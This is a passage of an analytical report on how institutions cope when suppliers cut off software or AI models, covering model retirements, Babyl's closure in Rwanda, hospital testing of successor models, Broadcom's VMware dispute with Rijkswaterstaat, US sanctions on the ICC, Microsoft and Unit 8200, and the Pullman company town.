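In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it instead of into a settings file. Only 3% of migrations took place in code that already had an abstraction layer, which is software between an application and its models that lets developers change the model in one place. Another 4% added one. An existing layer kept the repair fairly small, at a median of 20 lines, but somebody still had to make it, and those projects were late 70% of the time, against 72% for projects without a layer.

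Changing the code is only part of the time it takes to switch models, since an institution also has to check that the new model does the job. Most of these developers seem to have checked very little. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which compare new output with old, and 8% of the commits changed a prompt. A six-line change may therefore be quick partly because the developers didn't check how it affected the answers. An institution that has to test the replacement on a thousand old cases would need far longer, even if an AI coding tool wrote the six lines in a minute.

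### Where customers go

Few customers leave a provider when it retires a model, even though this is a good time to leave because they have to change models anyway. Of the 2,236 migrations whose messages named a destination, 8% went to another provider, roughly 70% stayed with the company that had retired the model, and 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than others.

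*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that customers can leave an AI provider fairly easily because their own code is portable. The small repairs support the premise that code is portable, at least for simple applications, yet hardly anyone left. Leaving may be harder than the code suggests, because prompts and staff experience fit one company's models. Or the successor may have been better than the old model, and changing the model name was the easiest option. Kim's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second is at least as likely for a small project.

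When a provider retires a model, customers who stay have to take the successor with its own price, settings and refusals. A laboratory whose prompts worked on the old model may find that the new model's safety classifier blocks them. It would then face a new limit after it had already committed to the provider. A retirement isn't a veto in itself, because the provider makes no demand and customers can't keep the old model running by making concessions.

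### From open-source projects to hospitals and ministries

Kim's sample consists of public code, much of it probably written by hobbyists, students and small firms. It leaves out projects that ended when their model was retired and those that migrated without naming it. A hospital or ministry would often have someone to read suppliers' notices, and its software vendor might handle the change. But the notice may also have to pass through more vendors, and the institution may have longer checks to complete afterwards. The 82% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often such institutions are late.

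The delays in the sample were probably due more to neglect than to provider power. Sixty days is ample time for a six-line repair. If the difficulty of switching had caused the delays, the complicated applications should have been late most often, but 65% of the fine-tuned ones were late, compared with 73% of those that used only prompts. Some developers first learned of the retirement from the error message. Kim points out that an email to whoever created the account is useless if that person was a contractor who has since left, and suggests putting a warning in the model's responses, where the running software could detect it.

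The worked example in the first section assumed that a customer starts to switch on the day it gets notice. If A is the delay before anyone starts, the gap in service becomes

max(0, A + T − N)

For a typical project in Kim's study, T is perhaps a day and N is 60 days or more, so A causes nearly all the trouble. An institution can shorten A itself by keeping a list of the models it uses and assigning someone to watch their retirement dates. If a hospital needs six months to test a replacement, T is three times Anthropic's minimum notice. Even if the hospital starts work the day notice is given, it will be without a tested model for about four months, and only the provider can lengthen N.

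Customers can sometimes win more time. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed longer to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced a final withdrawal date, giving most users 15 days' notice. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o in the custom chatbots they had built until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else, according to OpenAI's help pages.

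## Hospitals that depend on an outside supplier's AI

Extra weeks matter to a hospital because its staff should test a new model on their own patients' records before relying on it. A supplier can also shut down and leave no replacement to test. This happened in Rwanda in 2023, when the British company Babylon Health collapsed. Babylon sold remote consultations with nurses and doctors, supported by software that sorted patients by their symptoms.

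### What Rwanda had contracted for

Babylon opened its Rwandan service, Babyl, in 2016, and in March 2020 the government signed a ten-year partnership with it. The Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) describes the plan. Patients would register and book through a text menu on a mobile phone, and a nurse or doctor would call them back. Prescriptions would arrive by text message, and laboratories would return results through the platform. Over time, the platform would also compile the electronic medical records of much of the population. The state's community health insurance would pay for every appointment, as Postelnicu reported in *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government*.

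AI was a small part of Rwanda's dependence on Babylon. The country relied on the whole company, including its call centre, booking system and records. Babylon launched its AI triage tool there in December 2021, when its Rwandan service, Babyl, already had more than 2.6 million registered patients. Nurses and doctors still did the consultations.

Counts of Babyl's registered users near the end range from 2.4 million to 2.8 million, roughly a fifth of the population. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about half of the first 2 million to register had used the service. A better measure is Babyl's share of all outpatient consultations, which *The Medium Matters* (Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues, 2025) puts at almost 10% at the time of its fieldwork in 2022 and early 2023.

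### A month's warning

Babylon lost $221.4 million in 2022, and the New York Stock Exchange delisted it at the end of June 2023. A rescue merger fell through on 7 August. That day the company emailed its staff that it would begin winding down Babyl while it looked for a new owner, but gave no timetable, according to *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*, a post on the trade blog Telecare Aware that summarizes reporting by Forbes.

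Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl on the same day to work out a contingency plan, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Two weeks later, Babyl was still taking calls six days a week. A former employee told allAfrica anonymously that it stopped around 7 September. The ministry therefore had about 31 days' warning but no fixed end date, and the partnership had six and a half years left to run. Vota (2025) writes in *Babyl Paradox* that a fifth of the population lost access "overnight". That overstates how suddenly the closure came for the ministry, though it may have felt that way to a patient who had heard only that the service was continuing.

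The ministry advised people to go to their nearest health facility. Ordinary clinics were a real fallback, because they had handled about nine in ten consultations all along. But they were worse than Babyl in some respects, according to a study that Wellsjo and colleagues conducted before the closure. They trained healthy people to pretend to have malaria or a viral infection of the nose and throat, and sent them on 1,461 clinic visits and 1,071 phone consultations with Babyl. Both services handled malaria equally well. For the viral infection, Babyl's staff were about 30 percentage points more likely to avoid unnecessary drugs and tests. Callers also waited over an hour less, and paid about 20% less for malaria and 40% less for the infection.

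Clinics could carry on without Babyl partly because they had never worked closely with it. Staff told Furere and colleagues that they could not see Babyl's consultation records and did not know what its doctors had prescribed. Furere and colleagues treat this as a serious flaw, and for patients it was. But if clinics had relied on Babyl's records every day, its closure would have interrupted their work too. The safer way to integrate care is to keep shared records in a system that the state controls.

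Furere and colleagues also list poor integration among the causes of Babyl's closure. But their interviews ended in January 2023, seven months before the collapse, so interviewees could describe the service's faults but not explain why it closed. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* attributes the closure to the parent company's finances, and the dates support that explanation.

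### What replaced Babyl, and who kept its records

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Wellsjo and colleagues state in a footnote that a Rwandan company, Irembo, took over Babyl's operations in 2023. They also say Babyl handled 25% of outpatient consultations by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the service having stopped in September 2023. Furere and colleagues, one of whom works at Irembo, describe Babyl as halted while its system is redesigned. Irembo may have acquired the software without reopening the service, but neither paper confirms this.

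Mulisa, Mutabazi and colleagues, writing in a university magazine, present a government system called e-Ubuzima as Babyl's successor, but it seems to do a different job. The New Times' *Rwanda launches AI-powered mobile apps to improve health services* describes it as a platform the health ministry developed to replace paper records in public facilities. It now runs in around 70% of the country's roughly 500 health centres, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools*. A clinic can use it to look up a patient's history, but it does not by itself provide a doctor who calls patients back.

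The most important unknown is what happened to the patient records. The 2020 announcement promised that Babyl would compile them but did not mention who would hold them if the partnership ended. If the ministry never received a usable copy, notes from millions of consultations may be useless to the clinics that now treat those patients.

### Failure compared with a veto

Babylon's collapse was not a veto, because the company wanted nothing from Rwanda and no change in Rwandan policy would have saved it. Events in the United States mattered far more to its fate. The American insurer Centene, which accounted for nearly half of Babylon's US business in 2022, gave notice on 4 August that it would not renew one contract, and four days later it ended most of its others with Babylon.

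Whether a supplier makes a demand or goes bankrupt, a ministry needs to know how long switching would take and how much warning it would get. It can give in to a demand or take the supplier to court, but neither helps if the supplier has run out of money. A bankrupt supplier may also be unable to honor a ten-year term or a notice clause. A current copy of the records, the right to run the software and staff who know how to run it would help in both cases.

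When a supplier fails, its administrators may offer to keep the service running for a fee, which leaves the customer with much the same choice as a supplier's demand would. Babyl looked for investors and partners in August 2023, so Rwanda might have been able to pay to keep it open, although the press reports mention no such offer.

Vota concludes that health services need local ownership from the start. Local ownership would have protected Babyl from its parent's losses in America, but a Rwandan company could still have gone bankrupt if a phone service for patients on low incomes could not cover its costs.

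### How general models reach hospitals

Hospitals get general-purpose models by several routes, and the route largely determines who hears first about a change. One route is through the vendor of the records system. In April 2023 Microsoft and Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many large American hospitals, announced that they would build OpenAI's models into that software, at first to draft replies to patients' messages. Under this arrangement, the vendor receives the notice of a model's retirement and can test the successor once for all its customers, which saves each hospital a great deal of work. If the vendor's testing misses a fault, every hospital gets that fault at the same time.

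Hospitals can also come to depend on dictation tools, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note. Microsoft announced one, Dragon Copilot, in March 2025. Doctors who lose such a tool can immediately go back to typing, but that works less well if the hospital has since booked more patients into each clinic because it expected notes to take less time.

Hospitals also sign up with providers directly. In January 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for health care organisations and named Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the first users. Anthropic introduced a health care version of Claude within days. A hospital that buys directly should receive the provider's notices itself, but it has no vendor to do the testing.

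It is unclear whether any hospital has yet lost a clinical tool because a provider changed, repriced or retired the general model the tool runs on. The closest case from 2026 is the March suspension of Anthropic's models at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the largest hospital system in the United States. It is also unclear whether the suspension affected any patient's care.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an Epic program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the program was raising too many false alarms. Doctors and nurses went on looking for sepsis as they had before. The hospital could act quickly because it could turn the program off itself and its staff could still detect sepsis without it. Staff at a hospital that has used an AI tool for ten years may no longer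 have the skill to work without it.

### Why a changed model needs a new local test

Hospitals test a tool locally because the vendor's figures may not hold for their own patients. The important figure is often sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the tool correctly flags. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the same sepsis program had missed two-thirds of their hospital's sepsis cases at the alert setting used there, far more than Epic's figures had suggested.

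A local result applies to one combination of model, instructions, settings and patients. Suppose a hospital asks a general model to rate each emergency patient's risk of sepsis from 1 to 10, and a nurse checks everyone rated 7 or higher. The successor model may rank patients just as well but give lower ratings overall, so that many patients who used to get a 7 now get a 6. Sensitivity then falls because the nurse no longer checks those patients. If the hospital notices the change, it can fix this by lowering the cut-off to 6.

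Other changes are harder to fix. For example, the new model may skip a section of a long record. There is no single correct way to draft a note, so clinicians have to read a sample and check for omissions and invented details. A higher score on a public medical exam does not rule out these errors, since the exam doesn't include the hospital's templates or abbreviations.

### US rules on changes to medical software

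In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes agreed in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review for each one.

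Under FDA guidance, a plan for changing AI software should describe the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and assess their benefits and risks. It should also set out the procedure for making the changes, including the test data, the pass marks and how updates reach users. The changes have to keep the device within its original purpose, so a tool cleared to detect strokes cannot become one that detects tumours.

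These plans suit a manufacturer that trains its own model. If the model belongs to OpenAI or Google, the manufacturer can promise the FDA that it will test any successor against fixed pass marks, but it cannot describe in much detail a model that another company has not yet built. The plan also binds only the manufacturer, so it does not oblige the provider to keep the old model running until the tests are finished. If the successor fails the tests or falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to get a new clearance, find another model or switch the feature off.

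US quality rules expect medical device makers to obtain, where applicable, a written agreement that suppliers will notify them of changes, but the rules set no minimum notice period. Much hospital software falls outside device regulation. A 2016 law excluded administrative software and some tools that advise clinicians who can check the reasoning for themselves, and a program that drafts visit notes will usually not count as a device. For these tools, the hospital's own testing may be the only check on a new model before it is used in patient care.

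### How long a hospital's test takes

Take a hospital whose tool has a sensitivity of 90%. Its safety committee wants to know whether the successor has fallen to 85%, and all the figures here are invented. The committee accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, in a test that looks for change in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If it compares one group of patients under the old model with a different group under the new one, the number of true cases in each group is

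n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The first bracket reflects the 5% and 80% standards, and p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 0.90 and 0.85. The result is about 682. A slightly more cautious formula gives 686, so 690 is a reasonable round figure.

Only patients who have the condition count towards the 690. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital must put 13,800 patients through the new model, which takes 92 days at 150 patients a day. This assumes the hospital already has good records of 690 cases under the old model. With 60 days' notice, the old model would stop 32 days before the test was finished. If doctors relied on the new model throughout the test and its sensitivity had fallen to 85%, it would miss about 35 patients whom the old one would have caught.

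The hospital can do better by giving both models the same patients. What matters then is how often the models disagree. Suppose the new model misses 8% of true cases that the old one caught, and catches 3% that the old one missed. Its sensitivity is again 85%, and the two disagree on 11% of cases. With d as that share, the number needed is

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − 0.05²)]² ÷ 0.05²

which comes to 343. The saving depends on the models making mostly the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 22% of cases and the hospital would again need about 690.

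| Method | True cases needed | Wait for new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients for each model | 690 per model | 92 days |
| Same new patients for both models | 343 | 46 days |
| Same stored patients for both models | 343 | None |

The 46-day method just fits into 60 days if the hospital starts at once, keeps the new model's answers from the doctors and can confirm each diagnosis quickly. The hospital cannot use this method once the provider has shut down the old model.

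A hospital can avoid the wait by storing a test set of 343 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and running the new model on them, perhaps in a day. The set also needs many patients without the condition, since a model could reach high sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone. The hospital should save the old model's answers to these cases while that model still works. Gathering and checking the records may take months, but the hospital can do that before any provider announces a retirement.

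Even a careful test will miss a real drop in performance from 90% to 85% one time in five, so finding no significant difference does not prove that the new model is as good. The test set is also too small to assess subgroups. If a tenth of the cases are children, the set has 34 of them, and a five-point drop would affect fewer than two. The hospital also has to keep adding recent cases, because record templates, treatments and the patient population change. A short live trial is still worthwhile, since old records cannot show whether nurses will ignore the new model's alerts.

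A hospital that gets its model through a records vendor can run a stored test on a new version only if the vendor lets it try that version before switching every customer over.

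## Cloud and software lock-in: three public bodies and their suppliers

Few hospitals have used a general-purpose AI model long enough to have had a serious dispute over one. But public bodies have depended on ordinary business software for decades, and some of their disputes with suppliers have ended up in court or the newspapers. Since 2024, a Dutch infrastructure agency, an international court and an Israeli intelligence unit have each faced losing software or cloud services they relied on.

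### Rijkswaterstaat and the end of perpetual licences

Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the country's main roads and waterways, uses VMware to manage systems for tunnels, locks and bridges. VMware is virtualisation software, which divides one physical server into several virtual machines that each work as a separate computer (NL Digital Government, 2026). The agency had used VMware for 15 years under perpetual licences, which gave it the right to use the software indefinitely. It paid separately for updates and technical help under a support contract.

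Broadcom, an American chip and software company, bought VMware in November 2023. From 1 January 2024 it replaced perpetual licences with subscriptions. Accenture's *Op Weg naar Weerbare Virtualisatie* (2026), a report for the Dutch government, explains that a customer with a perpetual licence who stops paying loses support but can keep using the program, whereas a subscriber also loses the right to use it. Broadcom also bundled more products together, so customers had less choice about what to buy.

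On 13 June 2024 Broadcom declined to extend the agency's support contract and offered a new deal for €18.65 million over three years, or about €6.2 million a year, according to GIXtools' *A timeline of Broadcom/VMware and Siemens licensing dispute* (2025), a repost of Network World's chronology. Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* puts the agency's previous cost at €2.1 million a year and the new one at €4 million, an increase of about 85%. The 85% figure comes from quotes that resellers sent in August. Broadcom's June offer was much higher, though it may have covered more products.

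The agency rejected the offer and said it would run VMware without support while it looked for an alternative. Broadcom then granted a series of short extensions.

| Date | Event | End of support |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2024 | Extension, if the agency signs a new agreement by 13 September | 30 September 2024 |
| 22 July 2024 | Longer extension after the agency objects | 1 November 2024 |
| 31 October 2024 | Final extension; the agency asks for three years | 23 July 2025 |
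| 5 March 2025 | The agency says it will leave within two to three years | 23 July 2025 |
| 27 June 2025 | Court order | Up to two more years |

The last date Broadcom offered was about 13 months after its first refusal. But the deadline the agency knew about was never more than nine months away, and in mid-July 2024 it was 74 days away. The agency needed two years to leave and could not plan its exit around a deadline that moved three times.

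It also started late. It announced its departure almost nine months after Broadcom's refusal, having spent that time trying resellers and asking for better terms. With that delay, the formula from the section on retirement gives

9 + (24 to 36) − 13 = 20 to 32 months without support

The agency could consider such a gap because the software would have kept running. An unpatched fault in the systems behind a lock or tunnel could be serious, and the risk would have grown every month, but no tunnel would have had to close on 24 July 2025. Under a subscription, the agency would have lost the right to use VMware that day. Accenture argues that a subscriber cannot skip a renewal to put pressure on the supplier, or move away in stages without paying, so it has to renew just to keep operating.

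### What the court in The Hague ordered

The agency told Broadcom on 11 April 2025 that it would begin legal proceedings, and the District Court of The Hague ruled on 27 June, 26 days before support was due to end. The judge granted preliminary relief, holding that Broadcom had breached its duty of care by refusing to help a long-standing customer leave. According to GIXtools' *Dutch court forces Broadcom to support VMware migration*, the ruling rested partly on the agency's use of VMware for vital national infrastructure. Broadcom had also refused to provide the source code, which would have allowed the agency to arrange its own maintenance.

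Broadcom must supply updates, security fixes and technical help for up to two years. The agency pays €1.8 million a year, less than the €2.2 million it had offered in March. If the two years began when the old support ended, they run until July 2027, about four months after the agency's earliest expected finish date and eight months before its latest.

The penalty for disobeying is €250,000 a day up to €25 million, which Broadcom would reach after 100 days. Techzine thinks Broadcom could easily pay that, but the penalty is large compared with what Broadcom could gain from this customer. Broadcom's first offer exceeded the court's price by about €4.4 million a year, or €8.8 million over two years, and the penalty would pass the two-year total on the 36th day. Broadcom might have had more reason to resist if it expected hundreds of other customers to ask for the same terms.

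Other customers have had mixed results. AT&T sued Broadcom in August 2024, saying Broadcom had refused to honour an option to renew support for two years, and the companies settled three months later on undisclosed terms. Siemens got its support extended after threatening legal action, but VMware then sued it in the United States, alleging that Siemens had used software without a licence, which Siemens disputes. Fighting a supplier may therefore be risky for a customer with incomplete records of what it has installed.

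### The International Criminal Court and one email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with an executive order under which the United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order barred American companies from providing services to Khan, whose email ran on Microsoft's software.

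The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to that account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. heise online's *Criminal Court* reported that Microsoft had blocked the account and quoted critics who called for urgent alternatives to American software. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

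The denial is consistent with the prosecutor losing his email while the rest of the court kept Microsoft's services. Microsoft confirmed in a statement that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", which leaves open who disconnected Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025) report that Microsoft suspended the account in consultation with the court and later changed its policy.

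The sanctions were much closer to a veto than the June 2026 export order, because Washington wanted the court to change its conduct, while the export order required nothing of the customers it cut off. If the court accepted the loss of one account to keep all the others, it gave way on a small point, though it is unclear whether it had any real choice.

Moving one person's email was easy for the International Criminal Court (ICC), but ending its reliance on American technology has taken longer. In October 2025, after a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government. Eleven months later, it was still working out how to end that reliance. *The US administration may see the ICC as an institutional pilot*, an interview by Anderson (2026),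 discusses this effort.

### Sanctions on the whole court

ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided the International Criminal Court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026 for fear of American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). Days later, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had also stopped working with the court.

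The United States announced sanctions on the International Criminal Court as an institution on 9 October. AFP's *US sanctions* (2026) describes them as a threat to the court's operations and quotes the court calling them an "assault on the rule of law". According to Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), the court and its supporters have six months to respond to Washington's ultimatum.

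Accounts conflict on what happened to the court's software after that date. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), citing a Dutch newspaper, reports that on the day of the sanctions the US Treasury issued an open-ended licence letting American technology companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's business software. But Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), published in Finland two and a half weeks later, reports that the sanctions were seriously hampering the court's daily work, partly by blocking Microsoft's services.

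The report of a licence is the more specific of the two. Sputnik is a Russian state agency, and the court has issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president, so Sputnik had more reason to exaggerate the court's difficulties than to play them down. The accounts may also be compatible, because a licence allows a company to serve the court but does not require it to. A cautious supplier could still leave, as ProcoliX did before there were any sanctions on the court as a whole.

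If the licence is still in force, the court's software depends on it, and the Treasury can presumably withdraw it at any time. The State Department told the Dutch newspaper that such exemptions are common when they serve American economic and security interests.

ProcoliX's departure weakens the case for simply buying European. A Dutch company may have American customers, use American banks or resell American software, and could lose all of them by serving a sanctioned court. Running everything at home also has risks. Accenture points out that when Russia invaded, Ukraine had to move government servers quickly into foreign clouds and data centres because they were no longer safe in its own buildings.

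### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft (2025) announced the outcome of its review on 25 September. It had examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the Israeli defence ministry's files. It found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft told the ministry that it would disable particular subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI. The ministry's other work with Microsoft, such as cybersecurity, continued.

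The unit had apparently moved its archive already. According to the Guardian, it took as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. That speed is plausible, since a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over a week to copy 8,000 terabytes. At a tenth of that speed, the copy would take about two and a half months.

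Besides the recordings, analysts need software that transcribes the calls, searches them and controls who may listen, and it is unclear how soon the unit had that software working elsewhere. If it lost some of those tools for months, Microsoft's decision had more effect than the fast transfer of the recordings suggests.

Even so, Microsoft had little power to stop the surveillance. Its decision may have mattered more as a public statement of what it would not support, much like Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The restriction was also a term of sale that predated the dispute, and Microsoft enforced it late. Microsoft does not read customers' files, so without the journalists it might not have enforced the restriction at all.

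### Notice and switching time compared

| | Rijkswaterstaat | International Criminal Court | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | An end to support unless the agency subscribed | Sanctions on the prosecutor, then on the court | Closure of storage and AI subscriptions |
| Holder of the power | Broadcom | US government | Microsoft |
| Notice | About 13 months, in pieces | About three months at most for the prosecutor; a six-month ultimatum for the court | Seven weeks from the press report to the announcement |
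| Switching time | Two to three years, by its own estimate | Unfinished after eleven months | Days for the data, reportedly |

Seven weeks was apparently plenty of time for Unit 8200 to move its recordings, because it had only files to copy. Rijkswaterstaat had the longest notice, but it was still far too short because the Dutch agency's systems have to keep working during the move. Moving away from VMware is slow, according to TechCentral.ie, because customers have built their systems around its own interfaces, tools and management software, so engineers have to rewrite or repackage those systems, test them again and switch them over without interrupting service.

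Accenture assesses ten alternatives to VMware, including several open-source ones, so the problem was not a shortage of rivals. But Accenture expects a government body to need between one and several years to choose and install a replacement. It sells this kind of work, so it has some reason to stress how much is involved, but its estimate agrees with the agency's.

What the customer could do also depended on who held the power. Rijkswaterstaat could sue Broadcom in a Dutch court, and Unit 8200 could switch to one of Microsoft's competitors. Suing Microsoft would have been of little use to the ICC, because Microsoft could answer that it had no choice under American law.

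### What carries over to AI models

An institution that calls an AI model with written prompts has much less to rebuild than a VMware customer. In Kim's study of retired models, the typical repair to such an application added six lines of code. Institutions have more to rebuild as they adopt more of a provider's other tools, such as document stores and software for running agents. A ministry that builds a whole casework system on these tools could have as much to rebuild as a VMware customer.

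Staff experience ties customers to both software and AI suppliers. Accenture finds that almost every alternative to the leading virtualisation programs requires new expertise and different ways of running the system. A public body can hire an engineer who already knows a rival's virtualisation software, or train its own staff. But its staff have to find out for themselves how a rival's AI model handles the body's own letters and case files, because nobody has tried it yet. They may need only weeks to learn the basics.

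Bundled contracts pose almost the same risk with AI as with other software. Tesco, the British supermarket chain, alleges that from 28 January 2026 it could get support for VMware software it already owned only by paying for a bundle that included products it did not need. The proposal Tesco rejected had a seven-year term, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2025). The American health company UnitedHealthcare says that Broadcom tied the renewal of one product to the renewal of VMware to extract hundreds of millions of dollars more. These are the customers' claims in litigation. A provider that sells a model together with storage and office software could do the same, and the customer could then lose all of them in a dispute over one. Microsoft's action against the Israeli ministry covered both storage and AI services.

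A hosted AI model is much more like a VMware subscription than a perpetual licence. Rijkswaterstaat could refuse Broadcom's price and still operate its tunnels for months, whereas a customer loses the use of a hosted model as soon as access ends. A court order could in principle extend access, but the customer would need to get it before the shutdown date.

AI providers can also enforce their terms far more closely than a storage company can. Microsoft learned about Unit 8200's recordings from the press, whereas an AI provider's safety classifier can block a request that breaks its terms as it arrives, without anyone investigating the customer.

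### What a customer can and cannot copy

A customer can move its data to a new supplier and prove that all of it arrived intact. Before and after the move, the customer uses a standard method to turn each file into a 256-digit binary number, which serves as the file's fingerprint. If a file was accidentally damaged, the chance that its two numbers would still match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Laws such as the EU's Data Act can require cloud companies to let customers take their data with them.

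A customer leaving an AI provider can take its prompts, its documents and a log of past answers, but not the model that produced those answers, because the provider keeps the weights. The customer could train another model on the logged answers, but the result would only approximate the original and would be least reliable on unusual cases, which the log hardly covers. The provider's terms may also forbid such training.

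No one can check a replacement model with a fingerprint, either. The customer, like the hospital in the previous section, has to test it on a sample of cases, and two models can agree on all of those cases and still differ on the next one. A storage customer spends most of the switching time copying files and rebuilding the software around them, and both jobs have a definite end. A customer that changes models has to decide how much testing is enough, and the testing will take longer when a wrong answer has more serious consequences.

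## Company towns: when the employer was also landlord and shopkeeper

Microsoft could close the Israeli ministry's storage and AI services together because the ministry bought both from it. Workers in American company towns depended on a single company for far more. Their employer owned their houses as well as the workplace, so a worker who fell out with it could lose a job and a home in the same week. The company often owned the shop, the school and the water supply too. At Gary, West Virginia, U.S. Steel also controlled the local government, according to the Richmond Fed.

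### Wages and rents at Pullman

Pullman, Illinois, just south of Chicago, belonged to a company that ran sleeping cars on about three-quarters of the country's railway mileage. From 1880 the company built a factory there, with brick houses, parks, schools, a gasworks and sewers. It rented the shops to outside merchants, and residents could buy their groceries anywhere, but it would not sell anyone land. The founder, George Pullman, and his second vice-president, T. H. Wickes, defended this policy to a federal inquiry in 1894. They explained in *The Strike at Pullman* that selling even one plot could have let in bars and other "disreputable places".

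A depression in 1893 ended most orders for new railway cars. Between September 1893 and May 1894 the company cut wages by about 25% on average but did not lower rents, according to *The Pullman Strike*, an extract from the United States Strike Commission's report. Pullman and Wickes put the cut at 19% for all shop workers and 22.8% for skilled mechanics, whose pay fell from $2.63 to $2.03 for a ten-hour day.

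The commission found that the town's rents were 20% to 25% higher than those for similar homes nearby, leaving aside its looks and sanitation. The company replied that the neighbouring houses had no sewers or indoor toilets, and that its own houses earned less than 4% a year instead of the planned 6%. Both accounts may be right, since the company made little from its houses while tenants paid for parks and paving that they might have preferred to do without that winter.

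Short hours could hurt workers even more than lower pay rates. According to the company's own figures, a worker named Coombs earned $345.68 in the year to April 1894, because the company had little more than half-time work for him. His rent was $15 a month, or $180 a year, which was 52% of his pay. If he had worked full hours at his old rate of 25 cents an hour, rent would have taken about a quarter of his pay.

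The Pullman company treated wages and rents as separate matters. It cut wages as the market fell but refused to lower rents, even when a group of prominent Chicagoans suggested that competition should apply to both. An ordinary landlord whose tenants had lost a fifth of their income might have had to lower the rent to keep them. The commission reported that Pullman's workers stayed because they expected the company to favour its tenants when work was short.

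Pullman and Wickes answered that fewer than a third of the shop workers were tenants, but their figures show that another third lodged in the town.

| Where shop workers lived | 30 April 1894 | 24 August 1894, after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| In homes they owned, outside the town | 563 | 461 |
| Elsewhere outside the town | 560 | 871 |
| In the town, as company tenants | 1,026 | 466 |
| In the town, as lodgers | 1,135 | 539 |
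| Total | 3,284 | 2,337 |

The share of workers who rented from the company fell from 31% to 20%, so the company does not seem to have favoured its tenants when it rehired. But some tenants may have moved out or refused to come back, and workers who feared for their jobs in the winter of 1893 could not have known how the company would behave the next August.

### The strike

About 2,500 Pullman workers walked out on 11 May 1894. The company laid off the other 600 and closed the shops until August. It refused arbitration, arguing that its losses on car-building contracts were a fact, not a matter of opinion. It could wait because its sleeping-car leases still brought in money, according to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*. By Hirschman's reasoning, this ability to wait gave the company power over workers who had no other income.

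In late June the American Railway Union, which many of the workers had joined, stopped handling Pullman cars, and rail traffic stalled across the country. The federal government obtained a court order against the boycott and sent in troops. Dozens of people died in the fighting around Chicago, and the boycott collapsed in mid-July. Anyone who wanted work at Pullman afterwards had to leave the union, according to the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*.

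The company made little effort to evict strikers or collect overdue rent, so its power as landlord did not obviously decide the strike. That power may have mattered more before the strike. The United States Strike Commission concluded in *Pullman's Palace Car Company* that conditions in the town let managers assert an "assumed right to fix wages and rents absolutely" and discouraged the independence that leads to unions. The workers had never organised before March 1894. But the commission also found that the company had paid well until mid-1893, which might equally explain why they had not organised sooner.

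The company's several roles also helped it in smaller ways. It paid a doctor to treat injured workers, and he also took down their accounts of the accident, urged them to accept the company's offer and, if they sued, usually testified for the company. The commission found no evidence that he had abused their confidence.

### Scrip and the company store

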